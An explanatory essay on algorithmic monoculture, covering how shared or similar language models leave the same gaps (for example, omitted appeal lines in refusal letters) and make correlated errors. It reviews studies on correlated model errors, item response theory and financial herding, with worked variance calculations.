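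Studies of social bias give some idea of how much of the original model survives fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, reviews earlier experiments and reports that most found little relation between a model's biases before and after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning removes shared gaps, because most of those experiments used older models of a different design, and they often measured bias differently at the two stages. Two different measures may not correlate even if the bias has not changed.

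Sivakumar and colleagues found more persistence when they used a single measure to compare newer models with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning made the biases somewhat smaller but hardly changed the pattern of which occupations the models treated as male or female. For two of the models, Mistral and Falcon, the correlation between the original and fine-tuned patterns was above 0.98. Training on an office's own letters might change more than this general-purpose tuning did.

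### What an office's prompt can change

Most offices would probably prompt the model rather than fine-tune it. Prompting needs no training data, special hardware or expertise, and Sivakumar and colleagues note that it is sometimes the only method available. The prompt may contain instructions, a template, a few example letters and the facts of the case.

Prompts do make deployments differ. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models, both open and commercial, on six prediction tasks with four prompt variations. The models resembled one another, but it was rare for all of them to exclude the same person and leave her no recourse. The more systems a person can try, the less likely it is that all of them fail her, so this result is hard to compare with results for three services. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt changed. Ganesh, in *From Model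 Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity*, describes a related effect, in which prompts that perform about equally well overall produce very different outputs in individual cases.

This weakens the assumption that a free attribute is either in all the letters or in none. As a rough calculation, suppose the shared model lacks 20 of the 100 unrewarded qualities, and each office's prompt happens to reverse the model's default on a random tenth of the list. On average, an office then regains 2 of the missing 20 and loses 8 of the other 80, so it lacks 26.

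| Share of defaults that each prompt reverses | Qualities that one office lacks | Qualities that two offices both lack | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| One in ten | 26 | 17 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| One in four | 35 | 16.3 | 12.3 | 1.3 |

If each office reversed one default in ten at random, a quality missing from the model would still appear in about 10 of the 100 offices, and the other 90 could copy it. But the average letter would be worse, because when most good qualities are already present, random changes remove more of them than they add. The ratio can therefore fall without applicants being better off.

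Offices write real prompts to get what they reward, not at random, and they may leave everything else as the model would have it. Sivakumar and colleagues' main experiment is relevant here. They gave four models sentences that mention two occupations and then "he" or "she", and asked which person the pronoun referred to. Only half the sentences contain enough information to settle the answer. For each occupation, they took the absolute difference between how often a model picked it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. The bias score is the average of these differences, and zero is ideal.

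| Model | Open sentences: model's own preference | Open sentences: examples in the prompt | Settled sentences: model's own preference | Settled sentences: examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 45.9% | 27.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7% | 38.8% | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.7% | 45.5% | 22.4% | 12.8% |

Bias fell in all four models when the sentence settled the answer, but barely changed in three of them when it left the answer open. The exception, Llama 3 70B, was the largest model, and today's commercial models may behave more like it than like the others. Still, the general pattern is what one would expect of unrewarded attributes. An office's prompt specifies the tone, legal grounds and length but doesn't cover appeals, so the model's default determines how they are handled.

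The study's main result is that each occupation's bias before prompting correlated with its bias afterwards at 0.94 or more. This shows that the pattern of bias across occupations survived prompting, but the amount of bias could still change, and in Llama 3 70B the average fell by about half. The study does not claim that the original bias caused the later bias.

Sivakumar and colleagues tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked reliably across models, tasks and groups of people. Wu and colleagues also found it difficult to counteract the narrowing of models' output. Both groups were trying to change a tendency that runs through much of what a model writes. A specific instruction such as "Add a paragraph explaining how to appeal" is much easier for a model to follow. An office that wants this paragraph can almost certainly get it, so the gap remains mainly in offices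 that never think to ask. Vaguer qualities, such as candour or patience with a confused applicant, may be hard to restore even for an office that does ask.

### Whether people catch the gap

A clerk who reads the draft before it goes out can add anything the earlier layers missed, but she may not notice that something is missing. If she wrote the letter from scratch, she would have to decide how to end it. When she checks a finished one, she mostly looks for mistakes in the sentences already there. If the office counts how many drafts she approves in an hour, she also has a reason not to add to them.

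Direct evidence on whether people absorb the faults of AI systems is scarce. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for it in forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. He took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each, he compared the last community forecast before November with the first one after the start of February 2023. He also asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) the same questions and tested whether the human forecasts had moved towards the models' answers.

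People's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' answers are partly accurate, and people's forecasts also become more accurate as news comes in. Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and not statistically significant (coefficient 0.023, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

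This null result is weak evidence about offices. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. The timing weakens it further, because the start of February 2023 was only about two months after the launch, and GPT-4o did not exist until 2024. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good. Their squared error was about half that of the best of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to any of them. Most importantly, the site scores them on accuracy, so accuracy is a rewarded attribute, whereas nobody scores a clerk on whether her refusals explain appeals.

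Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were overconfident. If people were copying the models, the two patterns should have become more alike after ChatGPT launched. Instead, the correlation between them fell from 0.87 for questions resolved before the launch to −0.28 for those resolved after it. The change was not statistically significant, and it rests on five subject categories, one of which had only six questions in the later period. Spiro gives more weight to the first correlation, which he thinks suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. With only five data points, the evidence for this is weak. If he is right, a human reviewer may overlook the same things as the model because the model learned from people like her.

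People's errors can overlap too. Toups and colleagues compared how two AI models and two board-certified dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. Both pairs failed together more often than chance predicts, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. But the models' rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

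Two doctors are too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to assume that human reviewers judge independently. Clerks who trained on the same course may all leave out the same sentence. The 70 offices whose clerks used to explain appeals are better placed, at least while those clerks still read the drafts, but their successors may learn from the software what a refusal looks like.

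## Whether rival companies' models have the same gaps

An office could try another company's model if neither its instructions nor its clerks put the appeal line back. Buying from several suppliers helps avoid a monoculture only if their models leave out different things. Researchers have compared hundreds of language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where mistakes are easy to recognise, and found that models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. They disagree about how much of this overlap is surprising, and few have looked at qualities that developers don't reward.

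### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards, which publish many models' answers to the same test questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer, out of the questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

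| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | How often an average pair picked the same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four.

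On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. A customer who switched between them for variety would have found almost no difference. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but products with different brands may contain the same model or a close copy of it.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay the same. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture (the underlying design) added 7.6. On HELM, the estimated rate of agreement was:

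0.602 + 0.022S + 0.055A₁ + 0.054A₂ + 0.026A₁A₂

S is 1 if the two models have the same developer and 0 otherwise. A₁ and A₂ are the models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. Two models of average accuracy therefore agree on about 60% of their joint errors if they come from different companies, and about 62% if they come from the same one. If they come from different companies and each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74%. Buyers mostly choose among strong models, and these agree on more of their joint errors, even across companies, than average models from a single company do.

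The similarity between accurate models' errors may come from the exam questions rather than from accuracy itself. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes that other models don't share, and their remaining errors may be concentrated on misleading questions. Some questions may also have the wrong official answer, in which case two good models are both marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. However, more accurate models also had more similar errors outside exams, when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues then used these ratings in a simulation of hiring.

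Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more detailed measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option, and not only of which option comes out on top:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each chose according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracy would do so. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so expected agreement is 0.52. If observed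 agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. The data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so this is not fully independent confirmation of their finding. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Developers may be tuning for the same things or on similar data, and the study does not separate these explanations.

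### A second supplier as a checker

An office could keep its supplier and pay a rival company's model to check the letters. Goel and colleagues tested something similar by having nine models mark other models' written answers without access to the correct ones. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese developer Qwen judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a checker from another company does not remove it.

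If the checking model also treats a refusal letter without an appeal line as complete, it will pass the letter. The manager may then feel safer, because two companies' models have approved it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives another reason for caution, an exploratory comparison in which GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicted. As with drafting, telling the checking model to look for the appeal line would probably work, if the manager thought to do so.

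### Forecasts that miss together

Spiro's study of the forecasting site Metaculus also compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with each other, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise". Each model forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and Spiro calculated its error on each question by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

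All the questions had been settled before the models saw them, so the models may have learned some answers in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as suspect because all three models were right and nearly certain. The average correlation was 0.78 on the other 414 questions, compared with 0.77 on the full set, so leaked answers do not explain the correlation.

The way Spiro calculated the errors may explain more of the correlation. Each error is the difference between a model's forecast and the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, this alone pushes the correlations up. Suppose that 30% of the events happen, and that two forecasters have no idea which ones. Each gives answers that vary at random around 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors correlate at 0.84, because both tend to be far too low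 when an event happens and somewhat too high when it does not. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier researchers measured errors in the same way.

All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. A user who averaged the three forecasts would still have overestimated it.

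### What counts as too much agreement

The chance figures that Kim and colleagues used also depend on the assumption that every wrong option is equally tempting. People who set exams try to write wrong options that mislead. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the errors and the other two attract 15% each, two models that err independently will still pick the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time when both are wrong, which is not far below the 60% observed on HELM.

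Jo and colleagues' paper on the subjectivity of monoculture generalizes this kind of objection. They point out that Kim's and Goel's null models allow for accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. Unrelated models can fail together on hard questions, just as unrelated screening systems can fail on applicants with unusual records. The challenge comes from within the field, since co-author Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study and co-author Manish Raghavan co-wrote the paper that gave monoculture its strict definition.

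To allow for difficulty, Jo's team used item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. In its simplest form, the probability that a model gets a question right is:

Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, and d is higher for easier questions. The number a measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones, and the function Φ turns any number into a probability. The analysis has four steps.

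1. Estimate θ for every model, and a and d for every question, from the full record of right and wrong answers.
2. Use the formula to predict each model's chance of success on each question.
3. Subtract this prediction from the actual result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference is the residual.
4. Correlate the residuals of each pair of models across all the questions. A positive correlation means that the two agree more than ability and difficulty can explain.

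The residuals give the most weight to surprising failures. If two models fail a hard question on which each had a predicted 30% chance of success, both residuals are −0.3 and their product is 0.09. If they fail an easy question on which each had a 95% chance, the product is about 0.90, so that failure counts about ten times as much as evidence of a shared gap. Jo's team also treated each answer option as a separate item, so their null model can account for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions.

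The team applied the earlier measures and the new one to updated versions of the same two leaderboards. The leaderboard models looked strongly correlated under null models that left out question difficulty. When the null model accounted for difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This suggests that much of the apparent monoculture arose because some questions are harder than others.

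Goel and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not an important reason why similarity rises with accuracy. But this check addresses only the trend, not whether models at any one level of accuracy are more alike than difficulty alone would make them.

But Jo's team prove that, for any pattern of agreement, a null model can make the systems look independent if it allows for enough hidden properties of the questions. As they made their own null model more complex, the unexplained correlations moved towards zero. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that the systems are independent, or that the null model has explained away the dependence the researcher was trying to detect.

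### Why a uniform population looks independent

Adjusting for question difficulty is especially likely to hide real similarity between models, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same mistake from the same web pages, they will all fail the question, and the formula will count it as hard and show no excess agreement.

Jo's team demonstrated this by changing which models they analysed together. OpenAI's models on HELM did not look correlated when analysed alone, although they probably share designs and training data. The correlation among them began to show as the team added other companies' models. The team found the same with 40 random forests (a standard type of prediction program) trained on US Census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forests looked uncorrelated until the team added other types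 of program, including 25 artificial ones whose errors were independent by design.

They also prove a version of this mathematically. When the models or the questions are all much alike, many different combinations of ability and difficulty fit the answers about equally well, so monoculture is hardest to detect when the models are most alike. Their theorem limits this uncertainty to an amount proportional to 1/√h, where h measures how varied the models and questions are. If h falls to a quarter of its value, the limit doubles.

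The team's findings differ between the two leaderboards. On HELM, a single scale of ability describes the models well, which could mean either that they are independent or that they are too alike for the test to show it. The team leave the question open. On Hugging Face, whose models come from a wider range of developers, the models form two clusters. The clusters roughly match who made the models and how, rather than differences in accuracy or subject strengths, and the team conclude that some monoculture exists there. Unfortunately, the unresolved result is the more relevant one for most offices, because HELM includes the big commercial families such as GPT and Claude.

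The same problem would arise with refusal letters. Suppose researchers scored letters from 100 different models on a long list of qualities, and none of the letters explained how to appeal. Researchers using item response theory would rate explaining appeals as a very hard task and see nothing unusual in every model failing it. Adding letters by the clerks in the 70 offices who used to include the line would correct this by showing that the task is easy. A human comparison gives researchers a reference point outside the population of models, although they still have to decide which humans to include.

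A manager thinking of changing supplier needs to know whether the rival's letters contain the appeal line. If they don't, the reason makes no difference to her applicants, so the raw rates of agreement in Kim and colleagues' study are more useful to her than the rates adjusted for difficulty. The adjustment matters to a researcher who wants to know whether shared components caused a gap.

### Questions with no right answer

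All the evidence so far concerns accuracy, which developers measure constantly and work hard to improve. The mistakes that rival models share are the ones that remain after this work. Nobody does the same work on unrewarded attributes, and it is unclear whether this leads models to share more gaps or fewer. They might share more because no developer is trying to close the gaps, or fewer because no common target pushes developers towards the same result.

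Open-ended requests come closer to testing an unrewarded attribute. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They note that the datasets developers use to tune models mostly put correctness before variety, so variety goes almost unrewarded. Some training may even work against variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that the automatic scoring models developers use in training matched the human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A model trained on such scores may learn to favor one answer over others that people like about as much.

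Jiang and colleagues compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

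These scores look high next to the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, and Jiang and colleagues themselves describe it as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another that compared it to a thief. The typical similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest averages for rival models are about what we would expect from answers with no idea in common.

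Some excess similarity remains under the stricter comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues drew from a single model, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The 61% figure shows one model repeating itself, and the evidence on rival models is more ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if each model had an entirely distinct style, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

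Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may use the metaphor about as often as people do. Testing this would require human answers to compare against. The researchers tried to collect some online, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

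### Naming a city

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models and 301 Americans to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. One group only had to give a valid answer, another had to match an unseen partner's answer, and a third had to give a different answer from their partner's. People could earn a $1 bonus. The models received no payment, but when asked to match or differ, they were told that success would bring a reward. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

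| Task | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

One city is as good as another in the first task, so it is the closest this research comes to an attribute that costs nothing to include and that no customer rewards. Using two different models instead of two copies of one model closed about half the gap in agreement between models and people, but different models still agreed more than twice as often as people did. (The figure for rival companies may be a little lower, because some of the 16 models came from the same developer.) If the appeal line also costs nothing and brings no reward, 100 systems from different suppliers will not decide independently whether to include it, although the comparison of separate systems with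 a shared model assumed they would. Many may leave it out together even though no common reward is responsible. Separate systems would then protect applicants less than that comparison suggested.

Models also gave more varied answers when the instructions asked for variety, which fits the earlier evidence on prompts. Agreement between different models fell from 37% to 9%, still slightly above the human rate. However, copies of Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer 93% of the time even when they were supposed to differ. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better than the rest.

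### Mixing suppliers in a simulated market

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested whether mixing different companies' models produces more varied behaviour. In their simulation, 50 AI agents each booked one lorry load a day for 30 days, choosing among up to 20 carriers. On the first day, GPT agents sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier. That carrier was also the most frequent first choice of the Claude and Gemini agents. Dividing the 50 agents among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became, though with only five to ten runs of each condition, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

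The agents may have chosen the same carrier because it was a good choice, given the prices and reliability scores or ratings they all saw. That would be a case of common incentives, and using agents from more companies would probably not help. Telling the agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. The missing capacity information mattered more than which company had built the agent.

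### The missing comparison

Variety is the only plainly unrewarded attribute that any of these researchers measured across rival models. It is unusual because it describes a set of answers rather than any single answer. The finding that models name the same cities makes it more plausible that they also omit the same things, but it doesn't show that they do, because letters can vary widely and still all omit appeals.

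Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether rival companies' models have the same gaps. They could give each model the same case files, with instructions that cover only speed and correct wording, and record which useful but unrequested things its letters leave out. Comparing these letters with ones clerks wrote under the same instructions would show which omissions are peculiar to the models. The hardest part would be listing the useful things, because the people who run the offices have never had to write such a list.

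## When scattered losses become one large loss

Sharing a model does not necessarily raise the average loss, as the comparison with separate systems showed. But it makes the loss vary more around that average, and the extra variation matters only for some kinds of damage.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose each of the 100 offices has a 10% chance of dropping the appeal line. If the offices use unrelated systems, the number that drop it will usually be close to 10. If they all use one model and none of them alters its output, there is a 90% chance that every letter has the line and a 10% chance that none does. The expected number of offices without the line is 10 in both cases, but the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is 3 with unrelated systems and 30 with a shared model.

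Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the share of offices that lack the line is:

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

Here p is each office's chance of dropping the line, N is the number of offices, and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, one office's omission gives no information about another's, and if r is 1, all the offices do the same thing. The same formula can be written as the sum of two parts:

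p(1 − p)(1 − r) / N + p(1 − p)r

The first part shrinks as the number of offices, N, grows, but the second does not depend on N. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call the second part a floor, because adding participants cannot reduce the variance below it. The table shows how quickly the floor comes to make up most of the variance as N grows when p is 10%.

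| Correlation between offices (r) | Standard deviation with 100 offices | Standard deviation with 1,000 offices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% of offices | 0.9% of offices |
| 0.2 | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A correlation of 0.2 makes the spread more than four times as wide as it would be with 100 independent offices. Having ten times as many offices would barely narrow the spread as a share of all offices. More suppliers would help if their models had unrelated gaps. With ten such models serving ten offices each, the standard deviation would be about 9.5 offices. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because evidence suggests that rival models agree with each other more than people do.

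If letters have enough attributes that no customer rewards, a shared model is almost certain to remove at least one of them from every office's letters. The appeal line alone has a 10% chance of being lost everywhere and a 90% chance of being lost nowhere, which may seem like a reasonable gamble. But if the model has a separate 10% chance of dropping each of 100 such attributes, about ten will be missing from every office's letters, and the chance that all 100 survive is about 1 in 38,000. With unrelated systems, each attribute would be missing from about ten offices, and it is practically impossible that any would disappear everywhere.

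### An applicant with three refusals

Suppose three offices refuse the same applicant, and one letter with the appeal line is enough to tell her that refusals can be challenged. She is badly off only if all three letters omit the line. If each office has a 10% chance of omitting it, the probability that all three do is 0.001 with unrelated systems (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.1 with a shared model, a homogenization ratio of 100.

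| Each office's chance of omitting the line | All three letters omit it: unrelated systems | All three letters omit it: one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 99% |

If every office's targets crowd the line out, the chance of omission might be 95%. At that level, sharing a model raises her risk by only about a tenth, because she would probably have missed out anyway.

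The proportional increase is a little misleading, though, because at 95% sharing still adds about 9 percentage points to her risk, nearly as much as at 10%. The addition is largest when each office is slightly more likely than not to omit the line, then falls to zero as omission becomes certain. This fits the earlier conclusion that sharing matters most when the line costs nothing to include.

All of this assumes that one good letter can make up for two bad ones. If each office has its own appeal procedure and deadline, she needs the line in all three letters. The chance that at least one letter lacks it is 27.1% with unrelated systems and 10% with a shared model, so the shared model helps her.

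### Damage that grows faster than the number affected

If the only harm is that each applicant without the line loses her own appeal, the total damage is proportional to the number of offices that drop the line, and the expected damage is the same with or without a shared model. Sharing a model raises the expected damage when each additional failure makes the others worse.

Suppose, for example, that applicants who do not know what to do after a refusal all go to the same advice centre. If twice as many people come and each waits twice as long, the total waiting time quadruples. This kind of damage grows with the square of the share of offices affected.

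Let the damage be the square of the share of offices that drop the line, so that it is 1 when they all do. The expected value of a squared quantity is its variance plus the square of its average, so for unrelated systems with a 10% chance of omission, the expected damage is 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109. With one shared model, there is a 10% chance that the damage is 1 and a 90% chance that it is zero, so the expected damage is 0.10. The average number of bad letters is the same, but the expected damage is about nine times as high with the shared model. At a 95% chance of omission, the expected damage is 0.903 with unrelated systems and 0.95 with a shared model, an increase of only about 5%.

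A shared model might also be better than the separate systems it replaces, but to break even on damage of this kind, it would have to cut the chance of omission from 10% to about 1.1%. That is a demanding standard for an attribute that no customer asks the provider to improve.

Other kinds of damage have a threshold. Suppose the advice centre can cope with applicants from 20 offices but closes its doors if more come. Unrelated omissions would overwhelm it less than 0.1% of the time, and a shared model 10% of the time. If the centre could cope with applicants from only five offices, unrelated omissions would overwhelm it about 94% of the time, and a shared model still only 10%. A shared model is therefore more dangerous when unrelated omissions would rarely exceed the threshold, and safer when they would usually exceed it.

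Sharing a model can also reduce the expected harm when each further bad letter adds less damage, perhaps because the first few have already hurt public trust in all the offices. If damage grows with the square root of the share affected, its expected value is about 0.31 with unrelated systems and 0.10 with a shared model. In the extreme case, a single office's omission leads to an inquiry that is equally damaging whether one office or all 100 are at fault. An inquiry is then almost certain with unrelated systems, but has a 10% chance with a shared model.

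Nobody appears to have measured which of these patterns fits the loss of an unrewarded attribute. Two effects of the same omission could also follow different patterns. For example, missing appeal lines might overload an advice centre but do most of their harm to public trust within the first week.

### Traders with the same positions

Finance is the best real example of damage that grows faster than the number of firms involved. Suppose a fund has borrowed money to buy bonds. If the bonds fall in price, the fund may have to sell some to repay its lenders. If other funds hold different assets, it can probably find a buyer at a reasonable price. But if many funds have borrowed in the same way to buy the same bonds, they all have to sell at once. This pushes the price down further and forces more sales, so each fund loses more than it would have as the only seller.

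Markets therefore benefit when firms hold different positions, but no firm is paid to keep its positions different from everyone else's. A trader does profit from an idea that others have not had, but she gets nothing extra for making the market more stable. Variety among traders is thus fairly close to an unrewarded attribute, although, like variety in models' answers, it belongs to the whole group rather than to any one member.

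The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) suggests that AI could lead traders to take more similar positions, because they use the same few models or data, or because their own designs converge. Similar positions could make forced sales worse in a crisis, partly because individual firms may not account for their collective effect on the market. The Bank describes a similar danger in lending. If many banks built their systems from the same open-source parts and those contained an unnoticed error, the banks could all misjudge the same risks and misprice loans.

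These are possibilities, and the Bank of England also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Better risk management might leave fewer firms unprepared when prices move, and investment managers might use AI to offer more customised products, which would make portfolios less alike. When the Bank published its analysis in April 2025, autonomous AI trading did not yet appear widespread, and the use of AI to manage credit risk was still at an early stage. A year later, the Bank told Parliament that it was using scenarios and simulations to test the risks from AI, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

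In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists the sustainability of AI-related investment among its concerns about the world economy. A collapse in that investment could hurt many firms at once, even if no two of them used the same model.

History shows that similar behaviour can cause large losses. Khandani and Lo documented how many quantitative funds reduced their borrowing at the same time in August 2007 and suffered extreme losses. The Bank of England says that collective mispricing of risk helped fuel the debt bubble behind the 2008 crisis. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, trading algorithms with similar strategies briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of US shares. These events all predate modern language models, but they support the claim that damage in finance grows faster than the number of firms affected. They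 also show that firms can behave alike without sharing a foundation model.

### Simulated traders

Ross, So and their colleagues tested whether language models would trade alike. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, and analysts' opinions. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades responded to the gap and subtracted that response. They then measured how closely the remaining behavior, which included reactions to price movements and opinions, matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

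Remainders matched more closely between more capable models, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Because the remainders were similar, averaging any number of models could not bring the variance of the remainder below a floor of 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model.

The link with capability fits the finding that accurate models make similar mistakes on exams, but the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Each model appears in six pairs, so the 21 results are not independent, and at most four of the pairs could have had the same developer. Some of the similarity may also be sensible, since two good traders who read the same analyst's opinion might react in the same way, and the method counts that reaction as part of the remainder.

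Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the session and later fell to 90. In each run, traders based on one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model) bought and sold alongside others who traded at random. As AI traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely, because the judgement the AI traders shared was mostly right.

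In the last experiment, every AI trader received eight market comments in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the AI traders still improved the market. When all eight said that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose with the share of AI traders. In a market of only AI traders, the error was five to seven times that of a market of only random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

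The false comments went to every trader and told them to trade on the lower value, so a mixture of models would probably have failed too. This result is therefore not good evidence against a shared model. For the refusal letters, the equivalent would be a bad circular sent to every office, not a gap in one supplier's model. Random traders do not read comments and so could not be misled by them, but human traders, whom the experiment did not include, might also have believed eight unanimous comments.

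Different designs sometimes fail together. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built ten trading models that used language models to judge the tone of financial news, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. All ten made money in normal conditions, but all were vulnerable to headlines with hidden text or letters swapped for near-identical characters. In the worst case, manipulating the news about one stock on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. The researchers were testing the models' security and did not study how a market full of them would behave.

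Another simulation suggests that language models may be safer than simpler algorithms in some crises. A bank run has a threshold, because a bank can repay some of its depositors at once but not all. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) compared language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated well but were prone to behaviour like a bank run. The language models were less prone to it, and their behaviour was more varied and unpredictable. This seems to conflict with the similarity that Ross and colleagues found, but the tasks differed, and models that tend to trade alike could still differ in when they withdraw money from a bank.

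### Have real portfolios become more alike?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model what happens when investors use AI to look for the same profitable patterns. As more of them trade on a pattern, they use up the profit. The time it takes for half the profit to disappear is:

ln 2 / (θ + δ)

θ is the monthly rate at which the pattern would fade anyway, and δ is the extra rate that AI adds. With θ at 0.012 and no AI, half the profit disappears in about 58 months. Meng and Chen estimate that this now takes about 18 months, which means that AI adds more than twice the natural rate of decay.

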